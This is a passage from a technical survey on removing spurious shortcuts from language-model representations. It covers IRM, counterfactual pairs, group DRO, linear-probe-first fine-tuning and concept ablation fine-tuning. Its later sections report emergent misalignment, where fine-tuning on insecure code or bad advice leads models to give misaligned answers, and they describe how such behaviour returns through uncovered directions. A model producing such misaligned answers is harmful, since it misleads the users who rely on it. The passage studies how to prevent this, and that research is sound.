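These methods are meant for explaining or controlling representations, not for removing a shortcut. Concepts can also occupy separate regions without having separate directions, since distinct groups can lie along a single line.

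*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires no labels for the spurious concept, but it needs training data from several environments in which the shortcut has different strengths. If the presence of "!!" matched the contradiction label in 90% of one collection of texts and 70% of another, the best weight for "!!" would differ between the two collections. IRM penalises a classifier for relying on such unstable relationships.

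*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) found that IRM kept text classifiers from relying on shortcuts, even when the environments differed little and the labels were noisy. The shortcuts tested came from the label itself, a common cause, or biased selection of the data. Features that carry meaning required careful tuning of the penalty, which suggests that negation would be harder to handle than "!!". The finding concerns which features a classifier relies on, so it does not establish that the embedding keeps the concepts separate.

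Even a good result with probes may not be enough to show that concepts are separate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and passed them through two frozen language models. It then used probes and sparse autoencoders to look for features that each represented one concept. Most of the autoencoders' features were sensitive to only one concept, so the concepts appeared to be separate.

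However, when Mueller and colleagues changed the feature most closely associated with a concept, other concepts often changed too. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on unrelated ones. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. A stronger test of Zhang and colleagues' masks would therefore be to change only the genre of a review and measure how far its sentiment embedding moves.

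### When the labels almost always agree

All of these methods need data that distinguishes the concepts, and there is less of it when the correlation is stronger. With 50,000 sentence pairs and p = 0.99, each conflicting group has only 250 pairs. Zhang and colleagues could still build many triplets from these pairs, but the triplets would reuse the same few texts, and the masks might fit those texts without learning a general distinction. They did not test correlations above p = 0.85.

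Mueller and colleagues found that probes identified concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. For balanced binary labels, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to p = 0.75. Like other methods that rely on a concept classifier, CURE could also remove sentiment from the content vector when the correlation is strong. Kocak and colleagues did not vary the strength of the correlation to test this.

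At p = 1, no labelled triplets exist, and conditional independence cannot help because every contradiction has the marks. IRM also fails if the labels always agree in every environment, because the shortcut is then stable. Mueller and colleagues note that no model can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts differ can be enough.

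Training on pairs that differ in only one factor seems to work best when concepts are correlated. Träuble and colleagues trained models on such pairs of images, and the models often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the strong correlation in the data. Mueller and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on the differences between sentences identified concepts about equally well at every correlation up to 1, although changing its features still had side effects.

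Such pairs are easy to make for "!!" by adding the marks to a hypothesis or deleting them. Editing an aligned example this way also creates a conflicting one, so even a dataset with p = 1 could supply the triplets that the masks need. Topics and negation are much harder to edit this way.

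## Fine-tuning on balanced data or with the spurious concept ablated

If half of the hypotheses with each label ended in "!!", learning the marks would do little to help BERT predict the label. When researchers cannot edit the texts this way, other methods aim to keep the encoder, the part of the model that computes the embedding, from learning the shortcut. These methods change how often the model trains on each example, the order in which its layers train, or the information that reaches its later layers.

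### Pairs that differ only in the concept

*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds a copy of each training text with only the spurious concept changed and the same main-task label. This brings p to 0.5, so in the gradient argument the average push on marked texts at the start of fine-tuning falls from 0.4w to zero.

The marks no longer help the classifier, but they may still be in the embedding. Kumar and colleagues, who proved that probes can use main-task features they don't need, recommend also training the model to represent both versions in the same way. If h is the encoder and x and x′ are the two versions, a loss of this kind is

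L_mt(x) + L_mt(x′) + λ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖².

In the partly entangled embedding z = (a + βs)u + γsv, the two versions differ by 2(βu + γv), so the penalty is 4λ(β² + γ²). It doesn't depend on a, and it is zero only when β and γ are both zero, so that neither direction encodes the marks. It also doesn't use a probe, which could tilt towards contradiction. However, the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every embedding and compensating with larger output weights. A fair test would therefore compare the distance between the two versions with the distance between contradictions and non-contradictions.

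Kumar and colleagues argue that good pairs protect the task-relevant features by construction, and that the method would pass their clean-classifier test. How well it works depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. For example, pairs that differ only in "never" may not teach a model to ignore "nobody".

For simple concepts, people can write such pairs by hand or generate them with rules. For most sensitive or spurious concepts, however, nobody knows which words should change, such as how a tweet would read if its author had a different gender. Deleting a negation can also change the main-task label, and the penalty would then train the model to treat two texts with different labels as similar.

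Kumar and colleagues recommend this approach for future work but do not measure its accuracy or its effect on the embedding. They also suggest placing fairness requirements on the predictions instead of the representation, because requirements on predictions are easier to define. That could be enough for a contradiction classifier, but it would not separate the concepts in the embedding.

### Balancing the groups while the whole model trains

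Without such pairs, one can rebalance the existing texts. *Group-balanced sampling* draws equally often from each of the four groups. At p = 0.9, it therefore draws each conflicting text nine times as often as each aligned one. Balanced retraining of the last layer uses the same weighting, but only after the encoder has learned the shortcut.

With balanced sampling, training does not at first teach BERT to rely on the marks, but it can later. If BERT memorises the conflicting pairs, their errors no longer offset those on the aligned pairs, and training again moves marked texts towards contradiction. Discarding aligned pairs avoids repeating the conflicting ones but leaves much less training data.

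Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. Its objective, for model parameters θ and a loss L_g in each group g, is

min over θ, max over g, of L_g(θ).

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, multiply it by exp(ηL_g) at each training step, where L_g is the group's loss, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. If one group's loss stays at 1.0 and another's at 0.1, with η = 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows about 2.5-fold in 100 steps.

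Memorisation is also a problem for group DRO, because a model that fits every training group almost perfectly has little loss left to reduce, even in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed stronger regularisation or early stopping to generalise well. Group DRO clearly beat standard training on both text datasets in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

Balancing only the main-task labels is less reliable. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, 2024) found on text and image benchmarks that sampling the rarer class more often, or giving it more weight, can reduce worst-group accuracy as training continues. Discarding data sometimes worked better, depending on the structure of the groups. For "!!", balancing the classes would change nothing, because half of the training pairs are already contradictions. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept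 Level in Language Models* (2023) also studies data rebalancing, but for shortcuts based on whole concepts rather than single words.

LaBonte also found that, within a class, the covariance matrix of the minority group's fine-tuned embeddings had a larger spectral norm, so these embeddings varied more along their main direction. The spectral norm measures how far each group spreads but not whether two concepts overlap.

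Izmailov and colleagues' results give indirect evidence about the overlap. If group DRO had separated the concepts much more cleanly than standard training, it should have kept a larger advantage after last-layer retraining.

Data that are balanced from the start help more clearly. Holstege and colleagues got much better results from balanced retraining on BERT models fine-tuned at p = 0.5 than on those fine-tuned at p = 0.9. However, the training set at p = 0.5 has 25,000 different conflicting pairs, and resampling the 5,000 available at p = 0.9 cannot provide the same variety.

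### Training the linear layer first

Another approach changes the order of training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, first train the linear output layer on a frozen encoder, then fine-tune the whole network. (The first author is Ananya Kumar, not the Abhinav Kumar of the work on probes.)

Their theory uses a linear encoder B and output weights w, so the prediction for an input x is wᵀBx. For one training example with squared loss, the gradient with respect to B is

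2(wᵀBx − y)wxᵀ.

These updates change the features of the training inputs but leave a new input's features unchanged if it is perpendicular to every training input. This uneven change is the *distortion* in the title. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it can make wrong predictions from the new input's unchanged ones.

The gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so training the output layer first makes the encoder change less, as Ren and colleagues also found. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of ordinary fine-tuning outside the span of the training data, which holds throughout training, so early stopping cannot avoid it. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the output layer is trained first, this error stays at zero.

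The table gives average accuracies on six test sets that resemble the training data and ten that differ from it:

| Training | Similar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from the start | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the embeddings by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Training the linear layer first reduced these averages to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The encoder changed much less, as the theory predicts, but we cannot tell from these distances whether two concepts share a direction.

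All ten shifted test sets consist of images, and the method appears not to have been tested on a spurious concept in text. There is reason to doubt that it would help with "!!". Before fine-tuning, BERT's [CLS] vector contains little that is useful for detecting contradiction, so at p = 0.9 the linear layer would probably learn to rely on the marks. Its weights w would then point along the marks' direction.

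Suppose this layer predicts contradiction with a probability of 0.9 for marked texts and 0.1 for the others. When the encoder starts to train, the average push on marked texts is zero, because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average push on contradictions is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)w = 0.18w. The encoder would therefore start to represent contradiction along the direction that already represents the marks. The weights would change later, but the method could at first increase the overlap it is supposed to prevent.

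Training the first linear layer on balanced data should avoid this start, though the encoder could still learn the shortcut from later fine-tuning on correlated data. The quality of the pre-trained features also matters. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that, with a weaker image encoder, ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on unfamiliar animals, while training the linear layer alone reached 66%.

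Chew and colleagues' nearest-neighbour comparison could test, on text, whether training the linear layer first protects the embedding. After they fine-tuned a model on film reviews, the nearest neighbours of "Spielberg" changed from names such as "Goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". If the method works, "Spielberg" should stay near the other names.

Freezing some layers is a related option, but the right layers to freeze vary. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks of image networks typically help encode the spurious feature, while later blocks cause the network to forget the main feature. Where this happened depended on the dataset and architecture.

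### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. It deletes unwanted directions from a model's internal vectors while the model is learning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally. Collect internal vectors from the training texts or from the copy's answers to generic chat prompts.
2. Look for interpretable directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
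3. Read texts that strongly activate each direction, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
4. Fine-tune the original model while projecting out the selected directions in every forward pass.
5. Use the finished model without the projection.

CAFT does not need conflicting examples because it relies on a person's judgement in step 3 instead. It can therefore work at p = 1, where the training labels fit the main-task concept and the spurious one equally well.

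Casademunt and colleagues tested this on two kinds of multiple-choice task in which the spurious correlation held throughout the training data. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit the grammar of a sentence and ignore the link between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt combined two questions on topics such as sports, sentiment or grammar, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other.

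The test data reversed the correlation, so a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 0%. Models given ordinary fine-tuning generalised incorrectly on the pronoun task and on most of the double questions. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It worked better with sparse autoencoders than with principal components.

CAFT failed in one case that required telling questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, and Casademunt and colleagues had difficulty finding separate features for the two concepts. CAFT thus depends on the model already representing the concepts separately enough for a person to recognise them. Interpreting the directions also takes a lot of work, and automated interpretation was less accurate than human interpretation.

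Casademunt and colleagues also applied CAFT to emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on insecure code. Some of the directions they deleted responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. Principal components worked better than sparse autoencoders in this experiment. Deleting them reduced misaligned answers sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, their paper reports a reduction of about tenfold in one place and 18-fold in another.

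Both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples produced more misalignment than CAFT at the same level of code vulnerability, so CAFT did not work simply by making the models learn less. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random ones or the top-ranked ones taken without interpretation. These results are all behavioural, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned models encoded the unwanted concept in another direction.

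### Why the timing of the projection matters

If a model can predict every training label from "!!", its errors soon approach zero, leaving little gradient for learning to recognize contradiction. Projecting out the exclamation marks after training cannot add features that the model never learned. Projecting them out during training keeps the errors large until the model learns another way to predict the labels.

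The projection also changes which weights training can update. Let h be an internal vector and h̃ = (I − VVᵀ)h its edited version. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h̃, the gradient with respect to h is (I − VVᵀ)g, which has no component along the deleted directions.

Now take a weight matrix W that reads h̃, and let δ be the gradient at its output. The gradient for W is δh̃ᵀ. For any deleted direction v, h̃ᵀv = 0, so gradient descent on W leaves Wv as it was before fine-tuning. The direction returns when the projection is switched off, but W has not learned to use it for the task. (This is only approximate with LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices to W. That product can change Wv, although the loss never trains the change to be useful.)

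The projection also has to act before the marks reach u. If we projected out v only at BERT's final embedding, earlier layers could still write the marks along u, and β would grow as before. Even with an earlier projection, the layers before it can learn to encode the marks in a direction that the projection keeps.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares projecting out a subspace during fine-tuning with doing so only when the fine-tuned model generates answers. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice, using a subspace found in the original model by contrasting reckless and cautious personas. Projecting it out during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Projecting out the persona subspace only during generation removed just 36% of the misalignment.

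But the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so it is not independent evidence of lost ability. Giving reckless advice may be part of the persona that the projection removes. In that case the two concepts overlap, and over-removal is hard to avoid even during training.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a smaller scale. Switching off selected autoencoder features during generation left the rate of an unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning with those features switched off reduced it to 0%.

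Some edits after training do work. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) decomposed the change in a model's weights and discarded its smaller components. This reduced the accuracy gap between spurious groups on CivilComments by up to a factor of five, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. They conclude that the shortcut response lies in these smaller components. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* instead links the shortcut to a component that stands out. The findings may differ because the spurious factor in the second paper, a persona, affects every training example, while the concepts in CivilComments vary from comment to comment.

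That paper also objects that ablating a concept can remove information the task needs. Its method instead edits the weight gradients so that the model keeps the concept but does not learn the spurious correlation. Nadaf found that projecting his subspace out of the weight gradient barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. This shows that preventing updates along a direction is different from hiding the information there, but it does not refute the other method, which finds its direction in the fine-tuning update.

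### Replications and related methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the same idea as CAFT on Qwen2.5-32B. They deleted one direction, estimated from misaligned behaviour, while training on insecure code. With the deletion switched off after training, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% after deleting a random direction. The rate of insecure code was 8.0%, compared with 10.4%, so the model kept most of the narrow skill. Two further training runs also showed a reduction.

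Steering a model's vectors away from a concept during training can have the opposite effect. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7B model. They attribute this to the optimiser compensating by moving further towards the persona they were steering away from. Steering adds a fixed amount that training can learn to cancel, whereas a projection sets the component along a direction to zero.

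*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this compensation deliberately, by steering the model *towards* an unwanted concept during training. The model then already produces the concept, so there is less training pressure to learn it. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with five artificially added traits, such as overconfidence, this and related methods substantially reduced the traits, though by varying amounts.

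*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) is closer to the BERT experiments. It blocked autoencoder features in layer 11 of ClinicalBERT during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved prediction, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made it worse, so the choice of concept mattered. These prediction scores do not show whether the artefacts remained elsewhere in the embedding.

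### How a blocked concept can return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked inside the model for such alternative routes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original model. For features that increase with misalignment, the penalty is

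λ Σ max(0, f_k − f_k,original)²,

where f_k is the activation of feature k. Unlike CAFT, this allows the model to keep using the features at their original strength.

One setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. It also raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4.1% in relative terms. The penalty gave a better trade-off than four other methods, but the comparison did not include CAFT.

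Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all layers after layer 20, so its return did not require changes to those layers. Replacing the layer-20 vectors with those of the original model during generation eliminated the misalignment again. A new search found other features in layer 20 that could influence misalignment, and penalising these along with the first set kept it consistently lower.

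The model had apparently learned to encode the unwanted behaviour in directions that the penalty did not cover. The same could happen with "!!" under the gradient argument, because using any remaining direction that predicts the label still lowers the loss. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to ten passes through the data, so a test of CAFT on their task should check the embeddings for "!!" after every pass, using new pairs of texts with and without the marks.
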